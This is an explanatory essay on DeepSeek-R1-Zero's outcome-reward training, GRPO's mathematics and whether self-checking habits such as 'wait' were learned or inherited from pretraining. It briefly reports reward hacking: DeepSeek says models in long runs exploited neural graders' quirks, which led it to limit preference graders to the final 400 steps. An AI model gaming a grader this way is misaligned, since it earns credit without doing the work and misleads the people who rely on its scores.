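# DeepSeek-R1-Zero's unprompted reasoning behaviours as evidence about what outcome rewards shape

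## The training run and what DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. Like some earlier models, it writes out its reasoning before answering problems in mathematics, programming and science. Its training was unusual because DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a set format, and gave the model no worked examples of reasoning to imitate after its initial training on text. As the run went on, the responses grew much longer, and passages in which the model rechecked a step, dropped an approach or started again became more common, though DeepSeek had not asked for them. Many readers took these passages as proof that rewarding right answers is enough to make a model discover its own ways of thinking.

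A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of existing text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that text well. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text and does little else reliably. Given a maths question, it may write a solution, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a page of exercises.

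Two further steps usually turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on questions paired with the responses they want, so it learns to imitate those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer, so a muddled chain of thought and a clear one get the same score if they end in the same answer.

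DeepSeek skipped the supervised step and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a practice researchers now call zero-RL. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they made this choice because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores. The paper's supplementary information gives a more concrete reason. People who write out worked solutions tend to omit the moments where they stopped to check or changed their minds, so a model that imitates those solutions gets little practice at either.

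### How DeepSeek set up the run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, which already included a good deal of written-out reasoning.

For the reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gathered questions whose answers a program can check. The supplement lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, all in Chinese or English. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check whether they are valid.

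DeepSeek calculated the reward by adding the scores from two rules with equal weight. The accuracy rule gave a maths answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and it scored code by running it against test cases. The format rule gave credit for enclosing the reasoning between a pair of tags, so that a program could separate it from the answer. Neither rule scored the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network as a grader because it had found that models in long training runs learn to exploit the quirks of such graders, a problem known as reward hacking.

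At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compared the responses to each question to determine which to make more likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, producing about 5.3 million responses. The run took roughly 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental rate of $2 per processor-hour. This excludes the far larger cost of pretraining.

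Guo and colleagues equate the 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies a pool of about 208,000 questions. But the reasoning questions listed in the supplement total fewer than 90,000. The exact make-up of R1-Zero's question set is therefore uncertain, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the run.

The model received every question inside the same short template. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then provides the answer. It then specifies the tags, gives no other instructions, and ends with the question.

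The behaviours that followed are often described as unprompted, which is accurate up to a point. The template does not mention checking, backtracking or second attempts. DeepSeek-AI wrote in its preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), released eight months before the *Nature* paper, that it had deliberately avoided "mandating reflective reasoning or promoting particular problem-solving strategies". The run included no demonstrations of such behaviour, and no part of the reward depended on it.

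But DeepSeek did ask for reasoning before the answer, and rewarded the model for marking off a section for it. The template also describes an assistant thinking a problem over, and a base model will continue that description with whatever its pretraining text makes likely. So the presence of a chain of thought in R1-Zero's responses did not originate in the training. If anything is surprising, it is what the chain of thought came to contain and how long it became.

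### What changed during training

DeepSeek's headline result is on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 questions, the average accuracy of a single response rose from 15.6% at the start of the run to 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question and took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

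The starting score of 15.6% belongs to a base model that had not yet been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning and more general reinforcement learning, scored 39.2% on the same questions. A fair part of R1-Zero's improvement may therefore reflect a base model learning to answer questions. The rise from about 40% to 78% is harder to explain.

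R1-Zero could have seen the AIME 2024 answers in pretraining, because the exam took place early that year and V3-Base's pretraining data runs to July. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-token sequence with an evaluation question or its solution, but acknowledges in the supplement that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after the data ended, so memorised answers cannot account for much of the results. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

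The gains were largest on hard problems. DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero on MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, accuracy soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. On the fourth it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on the fifth from about 55% to 90%.

The average length of the model's responses to the training questions grew throughout the run, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with a sharp jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length it allowed. Guo and colleagues call the growth an increase in "thinking time" and attribute it to the model's own adaptation.

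DeepSeek measured what filled the extra length by counting words that tend to signal reflection. Three people each proposed such words, then merged their proposals into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". These reflection markers often open a piece of self-checking, meaning any passage that verifies a step, backtracks from it or reconsiders the approach. By the end of the run, the count of these ten words was five to seven times its initial level.

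Counting these words gives only a rough measure of self-checking, because "but" and "however" turn up in almost any argument, whether or not the writer is checking anything. DeepSeek also reported counts rather than rates, and a response several times as long will contain more of nearly every common word. The fivefold to sevenfold rise is therefore compatible with a large increase in self-checking, but also with a much smaller change in how often the model checked itself in a given length of text.

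The use of the word "wait" is more telling. It hardly appeared early in training, showed up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, then spiked after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek raised the length limit. Longer text alone would not produce that pattern, since a word that merely kept pace with length would have risen with it from the start. DeepSeek concludes in the supplement that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. The word counts show at least that the model adopted a particular way of phrasing reflection late and rather suddenly, but they cannot show whether it also began to do something new at that point.

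### The "aha moment"

The best-known piece of evidence from the run is a single transcript, which DeepSeek took from an intermediate version of the model. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The response squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and arrives at a fourth-degree equation:

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

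The passage that made the transcript famous follows a gap in the printed text: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, writes out the original equation and squares both sides again.

The fourth-degree equation in the transcript is correct. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and of its four roots only x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 satisfies the original equation. Squaring introduced the others. The lines that DeepSeek printed before the interruption therefore contain no error for the model to catch. The model interrupts itself in the language of a sudden insight, then restarts with the same step as before, and the excerpt ends before any answer. The omitted lines may contain an error, and the second attempt may have gone better than the first.

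DeepSeek also reported less flattering changes. R1-Zero's chains of thought were often hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through (language mixing). DeepSeek suspects that the mix of languages in the pretraining data caused the switching. Its page introducing the model also lists "endless repetition" among the faults. R1-Zero was weak outside the kinds of problem it had trained on. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1%.

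These faults are the same kind of evidence as the self-checking, because DeepSeek did not ask for or reward either, and both appeared in the same run. Anyone who attributes the self-checking to the outcome reward also has to explain where the faults came from.

### DeepSeek's interpretation, and how its wording changed

DeepSeek interpreted the run as a case of "self-evolution". Guo and colleagues write that they did not teach the model how to solve problems but "simply provide it with the right incentives", and that it "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". They present this as a reason to expect more from the method. In their view, human demonstrations limit a model to the level of the people who wrote them, and a model trained without them could in principle find better ways of reasoning that no person would use.

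In their conclusion, Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that the key to unlocking it is a supply of hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power. This differs from their claim that the model developed its strategies during reinforcement learning, which would mean that the outcome reward created something. If the reward unlocked existing potential, then pretraining did most of the creating and the reward selected from what it had produced. They make both claims without saying how much weight to give each, and most of the later dispute about R1-Zero is over this question.

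DeepSeek made the stronger of the two claims more emphatically in January than in September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to *Nature* reviewers' comments and added technical detail about the training data and safety.

| Subject | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Guo and colleagues, September 2025 |
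|---|---|---|
| Reflection and alternative approaches | They "arise spontaneously" | The model "increasingly exhibits" them |
| What the "aha moment" is | The model learns to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach | "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait'" |
| What reinforcement learning may unlock | "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems" | "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" |
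| AIME 2024, single response | 71.0% | 77.9% |

The most important change is to the description of the "aha moment". The January preprint described it as something that happened to the model, and as an "aha moment" for the researchers as well. The September version described it as a change in how often the model used a word, which anyone with the transcripts can check. DeepSeek also dropped its claim that this was the first openly published research to show that reinforcement learning alone can bring out reasoning in a language model.

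The *Nature* version kept some of the original language, including "self-evolution", "the power and beauty of RL" and the caption under the transcript, in which the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone". The reported results changed less than the wording. The AIME score for a single response rose by nearly seven points, for reasons that are unclear, but the starting score, the majority-vote score and the results on several other tests stayed the same.

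By then the January wording had been public for eight months. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have taken some inspiration from R1.

### R1 is a different model

Sun's remark and most discussions of the run refer to R1, but the run trained R1-Zero. DeepSeek released the two models together, and people often confuse them. R1 is the product, and it went through a good deal of supervised training that the experimental model, R1-Zero, did not.

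To build R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base with what it calls a cold start. It sampled chains of thought from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and ended in a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more in the same style, with people checking the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand of these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning much as it had R1-Zero, but with an added reward for staying in one language. The resulting model generated many solutions, and DeepSeek combined about 600,000 correct ones with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks for another round of supervised fine-tuning. A last round of reinforcement learning added graders for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the graders that model human preferences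 only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

All this work improved mathematical performance surprisingly little. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, two points above R1-Zero, but did worse on the Chinese olympiad, at 78.8% against 88.1%. It also trailed on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% against 75.8%. The main gains were in usefulness. R1's score for following formatting instructions rose to 83.3%, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

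The important difference between R1 and R1-Zero, for the question of what outcome rewards shape, is style. R1's chain of thought is chatty and personal. A sample from its fine-tuning data opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", and the next paragraph starts with "Hmm, okay". R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether. DeepSeek chose the first-person voice for R1 because users find it more engaging, and warns in the supplement that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

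That warning covers most of the DeepSeek reasoning that the public has read. It also applies to the six smaller models released alongside R1, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. When any of these models writes "wait" and backtracks, it may only be reproducing a pattern from its training examples. Of the models DeepSeek released that January, only R1-Zero developed self-checking without demonstrations during post-training.

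## How a reward for the final answer changes the reasoning before it

R1-Zero's reward depended only on the final answer and the format, yet training also changed the thousands of tokens before the answer. GRPO raises the probability of every token leading up to the answer if the answer is right, and lowers it if the answer is wrong.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the model has written 16 responses to a maths question. Four are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how much better or worse it scored than its group:

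advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are) is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all 16 responses use the tags, the format reward doesn't change these advantages, because it adds the same amount to every score and to the mean.

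With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share of correct responses in the group, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. If one response in 16 is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others each get −0.26. If 15 are correct, they each get +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87. A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for much more than a routine success on an easy one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bias because it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. When all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

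Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the algorithm makes a response more likely by making its tokens more likely, each given the text before it. Every token gets the advantage of the whole response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, calls this outcome supervision. It also describes an alternative, process supervision, in which a grader scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage depends only on the scores from that point on.

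R1-Zero's training used outcome supervision, which gave every step in a response the same score. If a response made a mistake, noticed it and still reached the right answer, the mistake got +1.73 along with the correction. All ten steps of a response got −0.58 if the first nine were sound but an error in the tenth made the answer wrong.

Such crude credit can still work because the errors tend to cancel over many samples. A token that has no effect on the answer gets positive advantages in some responses and negative ones in others, and Liu and colleagues include a standard proof that the resulting changes to its probability average out to zero. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so if the reward is the same whichever token the model picks, the updates favour none of them on average. A token that makes a correct answer more likely gains probability on average,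 though any single update also contains a good deal of luck.

### The objective as DeepSeek printed it

The supplement to Guo and colleagues' paper gives the quantity that GRPO maximises. With ρ as shorthand for a ratio that the supplement writes out in full, it is:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β DKL(πθ ‖ πref) ) ]

ρᵢ = πθ(oᵢ|q) / πold(oᵢ|q)

Here q is the question, oᵢ is one of the G responses in the group, and Aᵢ is its advantage. πθ(oᵢ|q) is the probability of that response under the model's current parameters θ, and πold(oᵢ|q) is its probability when the model wrote it. E is the average over questions and sampled groups. The algorithm can increase J by raising ρᵢ when Aᵢ is positive, which makes the response more likely, and by lowering ρᵢ when Aᵢ is negative. Liu and colleagues write the objective token by token and divide by the response's length,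 and this division is relevant to why responses get longer.

The "clip" term limits how far the model can move in response to one set of samples. To save time, DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. From the second update on, the model differed slightly from the one that had written the responses. If ε were 0.2, there would be no further gain in the training objective from making a correct response more than 20% likelier than when it was written, or a wrong one more than 20% less likely. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also describes clipping as a way to keep the new model close to the one that produced the samples. The limit resets with each new set, so it slows the model's movement without restricting where it ends up.

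The last term penalises the current model for moving away from a reference model, and β sets the penalty's weight. DKL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The supplement estimates it as u − log u − 1, where u is the probability of the response under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

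Developers who train a model on human preferences usually include such a penalty because their grader is a neural network, which may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that a program that checks answers does not have this weakness, and they drop the penalty. DeepSeek kept it but made it weak. According to the supplement, DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 in a companion run on a smaller Qwen model, with the same group and batch sizes as R1-Zero's, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps.

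At that rate, a run of 10,400 steps would use about 25 reference models. With β at 0.001, the penalty's pull on a response that has become more likely than it was under the reference is at most 0.001, while the push from a correct answer in the example above is 1.73. Guo and colleagues explain that the model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that they replaced the reference to balance exploration against stability. The objective therefore did very little to keep R1-Zero close to its base model's writing habits.

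### Common, rare and absent strategies

How fast a useful behaviour spreads depends heavily on how often the model already produces it. In a simplified example, the model reaches a point in its response where it re-checks its work with probability p and otherwise carries on. Responses with a re-check are correct 50% of the time and the others 30% of the time, a difference of 0.2.

The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. When the logit for re-checking rises slightly, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p). The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.2p, so its gradient (the rate at which it changes as the logit rises) is:

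gradient = p(1 − p) × 0.2

The factor p appears because the model has to sample a re-check before the re-check can earn credit. The factor 1 − p reflects how much room is left for improvement. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the logit of a sampled option moves in proportion to 1 − p, so sampling a near-certain option barely changes its logit, while sampling a rare one changes it by almost the full amount. Rare strategies therefore grow slowly only because they are seldom sampled.

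The table covers three starting values of p for R1-Zero's run of about 5.3 million responses, at 512 per step. Its figures are calculated as if each response had one opportunity to re-check and p stayed at its starting value.

| Starting p | Gradient | Re-checks per step | Re-checks in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 256 | 2.65 million |
| 0.02 | 0.0039 | about 10 | 106,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | one in about 1,950 steps | about 5 |

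At p = 0.02 the gradient is 13 times smaller than at 0.5, but every step still supplies some examples, and their number grows as p rises. With very small gradient steps, p takes a little over twice as long to go from 0.02 to 0.5 as from 0.5 to 0.95. Halfway through the time it takes to reach 0.5, p is still only about 0.04, so a useful behaviour can look negligible for a long time and then spread quickly.

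If the probability of re-checking started at one in a million, it would take about 17,600 times as long to reach 0.5 as it does from 0.02. The model would re-check about five times in the entire run, and the benefit of those five attempts would be hard to tell from luck. At one in a billion, the model would almost certainly never re-check, so the strategy would earn no credit of its own. Its probability could still rise slightly as failed responses became less likely, but so could that of every other option, good or bad.

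These figures do not predict how quickly R1-Zero's strategies became more common. A long response offers many opportunities to re-check, and a habit that the model picks up on algebra questions can carry over to geometry, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Optimisers also rescale gradients in practice. The order in the example still applies: common useful strategies increase first, rare ones follow slowly, and a strategy that the model never samples cannot increase through rewards for its own use.

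In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation with small models. The models had to compute the parity of 50 bits, which is the product of the bits when each is written as +1 or −1. In the pretraining data, a quarter of the examples multiplied the bits one at a time and the rest gave the answer directly. The models learned the long method well but could only guess when they used the short one. Because they used the two methods in the same proportions as the data, their most likely response was a short guess, which was right half the time. After a small amount of GRPO with a reward that depended only on the last token, they used the long method and got every answer right.

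Tsilivis and colleagues proved how quickly this happens for a simpler algorithm, STaR, which keeps the correct responses and trains the model to reproduce them. Half of the short guesses are wrong and drop out, so the odds of a long response double each round. At that rate, a long method that starts at one in a million takes 19 rounds to pass one in three, the level at which it becomes the model's default. A method that starts at 0.02 takes 5 rounds. These counts assume that each round has enough samples to contain the rare method, which at one in a million means millions of responses per round. With that many samples, STaR appears far more favourable to rare strategies than the gradient above.

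They also trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers on data in which only 10% of examples showed the working. These models never learned the long method during pretraining, and reinforcement learning could not make up for it. In all these experiments, the pretraining data already contained correct, detailed solutions. The results show how an outcome reward can amplify a method that the model has already learned, but not whether R1-Zero's self-checking began that way.

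### Selecting, carrying along, drifting and combining

A behaviour can become more common under GRPO for quite different reasons, and they have different implications for what the reward contributed.

The two-strategy example is a case of selection. The base model sometimes does something useful, and responses that include it succeed more often, so the update makes it more common. Guo and colleagues describe their run partly in these terms, writing in their supplement that the base model supplies plausible candidate solutions and reinforcement learning identifies and improves the good ones.

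An outcome reward can also make a useless behaviour more common if that behaviour tends to accompany a useful one. Suppose the model opens 90% of its re-checks with "Wait", and re-checks work equally well without the word. If re-checks rise from 2% of responses to 50%, responses with a "Wait" rise from 1.8% to 45%. The word becomes 25 times as common without contributing to any correct answers, and someone who counted only the word could easily mistake it for the cause of the improvement.

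A habit drifts when it neither affects the reward nor is tied to anything that does. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and a phrase appears in 8 of the 16, at least three of the correct responses will contain the phrase by chance about 28% of the time, and the update will make it more common. It will become less common equally often, and in the remaining 43% of cases the effects will cancel. Over thousands of updates, these chance changes can add up to a noticeable change in either direction.

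Two equally good options do not always get an equal push. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when a model chooses among several options, the push on each is its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model uses one sound method 30% of the time, an equally sound one 10% of the time, and a method that always fails 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so both sound methods have an advantage of 0.6 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation), but the pushes are 0.18 and 0.06. The more common method's lead grows only because it was already more common.

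Sinha and colleagues conclude that training inevitably collapses onto a few outcomes. When they tested GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, the trained policy put most of its probability on one region. But by their equation, the pressure to collapse weakens as failures disappear, because every advantage then shrinks towards zero. In R1-Zero, this pressure would tend to exaggerate habits the base model already favoured, including those no better than the alternatives.

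Drift could also affect how readable the reasoning is. The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* argues that many chains of thought lead to the right answer, that most of them are unintelligible to people, and that a reward that ignores the difference does nothing to keep the model to the intelligible ones. This prediction is only half right, because if readability has no effect on the answer, the reward doesn't push the model towards or away from it on average. A base model that starts out readable should stay mostly readable unless random changes accumulate or less readable text has some advantage.

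The remaining possibility, that the reward combines moves the base model already makes into a new procedure, comes closest to discovery. Suppose a hard problem requires six moves in a row: try an approach, test it on a small case, notice a contradiction, go back, choose another approach and verify the result. If the base model makes each move 10% of the time when needed, it will produce the full sequence once in a million attempts. But easier problems may need only one or two of these moves, so the model can solve them often enough for training to reinforce those moves. If training raises each move to 80%, the model will produce the full sequence about 26% of the time, even if it had never done so before.

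*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a related reason to expect more from long training runs: once the common, successful tokens have settled at high probabilities, updates can shift towards tokens that were initially rare but lead to high rewards. The usual test for such gains, known as pass@k, is whether the base model ever solves the same problem when given many attempts.

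The four processes lead to different expectations about R1-Zero, which later experiments can check.

| Process | In the base model's responses | Effect on R1-Zero's accuracy of removing the behaviour | In repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Present, perhaps rare | Accuracy falls | Grows each time from the same base model |
| Carrying along | Present, usually next to something useful | None, if the useful part stays | Grows each time, but may take another form with another base model |
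| Drifting | Present at any level | None | Grows in some runs and shrinks in others, with an edge for habits that were already common |
| Combining | Parts present, full sequence practically absent | Accuracy falls, mostly on hard problems | Grows if the run is long enough and easier questions reward the parts |

One behaviour can fall under several rows. For example, training might select for re-checking, make "wait" more frequent because it accompanies re-checking, and later combine re-checking with other moves into a longer routine.

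DeepSeek's count of ten reflection words cannot distinguish these processes, because any of them can make a word more common. The late surge of "wait" is more informative. Its use stayed flat for a long time and then climbed steeply, as the two-strategy example predicts for a rare but useful strategy, or for a word that spreads because it appears with such a strategy. But a habit that is no better than its alternatives can also spread faster as it becomes more common, and the higher length limit may have let the model finish re-checks that it previously had to cut short.

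## Where the self-checking came from

If the outcome reward merely selected R1-Zero's self-checking, DeepSeek-V3-Base must already have checked its own work now and then before the run.

### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

In March 2025 Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base on 500 competition questions from the MATH dataset, using R1-Zero's template. They searched the responses for self-reflection using both keywords and a language model, then cross-checked the results. V3-Base produced what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection.

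One question was about picking a random element from the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle. Partway through a calculation, the response inserts "awkward silence" and continues, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then correctly gives the number of elements in the first n rows as (n + 1)!/(2!(n − 1)!), which simplifies to n(n + 1)/2. In another response, V3-Base finds that an equation has no valid solution and writes, "Let's check if we made an error." A third response contains the word "Aha!", but uses it to introduce a trigonometric identity that might help, rather than to correct an error.

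V3-Base was a good model to test because it showed little sign of earlier training as an assistant. When Liu and colleagues gave several base models questions with no template, V3-Base, which they call a "nearly pure base model", was the least likely to answer the questions rather than continue the text.

These results rule out the simplest account, that self-checking first appeared during reinforcement learning, but training may still have contributed. When Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on the same questions, it self-reflected more often than V3-Base, though self-reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

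In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI, an American AI company, tested whether base models can correct mistakes. They planted errors in chains of thought and checked whether a model continuing the text could still reach the right answer. Testing copies of models saved at different points in pretraining, they found that the ability appeared early and improved steadily. OLMo-2-7B, an open model trained on 4 trillion tokens, showed some of it on six self-reflection tasks. In some of the tests, the researchers added "Wait," after the flawed reasoning as a cue. A model that can recover from an error when cued may still rarely look for one on its own, and reinforcement learning could have supplied the habit of checking.

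### What DeepSeek had trained the base model on

Guo and colleagues write in their supplement that V3-Base's pretraining data contained reasoning text because it included a large amount of mathematics and code. They acknowledge that some web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining.

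"Wait, I'm overthinking" probably did not come from the OpenAI answers. V3-Base's data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and OpenAI hid that model's raw chain of thought from users. The answers on those pages would mostly have come from earlier chat models, which tended to present a tidy solution straight through. V3-Base could have learned from them to set out a calculation in steps, but they contained few false starts.

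The self-checking more likely came from human writing. DeepSeek complains that people leave their checking out of written solutions. That is true of textbooks and sample answers, but much less true of forum threads, where someone posts half a solution, spots a mistake and starts again. An "awkward silence" in the middle of a calculation also reads more like a forum post than a textbook. But nobody outside DeepSeek can search the pretraining data, so this is a guess based on style.

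### Why "wait" looked absent at first

Liu and colleagues' examples are compatible with DeepSeek's own account of the run, in which "wait" hardly appeared early in training and spiked only after step 8,000. The examples show that V3-Base could write the word, but not how often it did.

If the word appeared 0.02 times per 1,000 tokens, for example, it would look absent on a chart, but early responses averaging 500 tokens would still give training about five examples per step to reinforce.

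DeepSeek's word counts also reflect the growing length of the responses. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), who traced the history of "wait" through the training of many open models in *Inherited, Not Invented*, note that DeepSeek did not divide its original counts by the amount of text. If responses grew tenfold, the fivefold to sevenfold rise in the ten reflection words DeepSeek counted means that those words became 30 to 50% less frequent per word of text.

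### Four habits, in Qwen and Llama

Most attempts to repeat DeepSeek's experiment used much smaller models, and their results depended heavily on the base model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same reinforcement learning to two models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

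Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the responses: verifying a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these habits before reinforcement learning and Llama mostly lacked them. To test whether this explained the gap, they first primed Llama by fine-tuning it on a small set of example solutions that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

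Their most informative test used examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers. Llama improved about as much after priming on these as on correct solutions, so it had not just learned how to solve Countdown from the examples. Priming on meaningless filler of similar length did not help, which rules out longer responses as the explanation. In another experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text selected and rewritten to contain more of the habits, which also let it catch up with Qwen.

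When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. Selection would be expected to produce this pattern, since Countdown mostly involves trying combinations and discarding those that fail. The experiment is good evidence that a model's habits before reinforcement learning can determine how much it gains. But it used small models on a game that strongly favours backtracking, and it doesn't show that a much larger model in a much longer run would also need priming.

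### Other replications

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to a wider range of base models, ten in all, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math models as well as Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They counted keywords and also used GPT-4o to identify behaviours such as verification and backtracking, and found that the two measures did not always rise and fall together. They report seeing an "aha moment" in small models outside the Qwen family, and believe they were the first to do so. They also found that longer responses did not always contain more verification.

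This weakens any claim that self-checking grows only in Qwen models. It doesn't show whether the other models started with no self-checking or with a little, which an outcome reward can amplify.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. They tracked reflection by searching for a few phrases and reported that it rose during training. But when Kou and colleagues sampled the finished 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems, it wrote "wait", R1-Zero's best-known reflection word, only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. If the model did learn to reflect more, it rarely used that word to do so.

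Many of these replications used Qwen models, which creates a further problem. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answered every test question even without a template, and suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on text that joined questions to their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, when given only the question, but none when given R1-Zero's template. A zero-RL run that starts from such a model with an unfamiliar template may therefore raise accuracy sharply, mostly by recovering abilities the model already had.

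### Where the word "wait" came from

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" because they could count it in any model without judging what qualifies as reflection. They sampled 120 models, mostly on MATH-500, and measured how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens. They treated a rate below 0.05, or less than one "wait" in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

The main comparison covers 18 zero-RL runs on nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, the final versions never wrote it. Phrases such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it. Nearly all the reflective words and phrases that opened sentences in these models' outputs were "however".

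| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL on a base model without it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, from a base model without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

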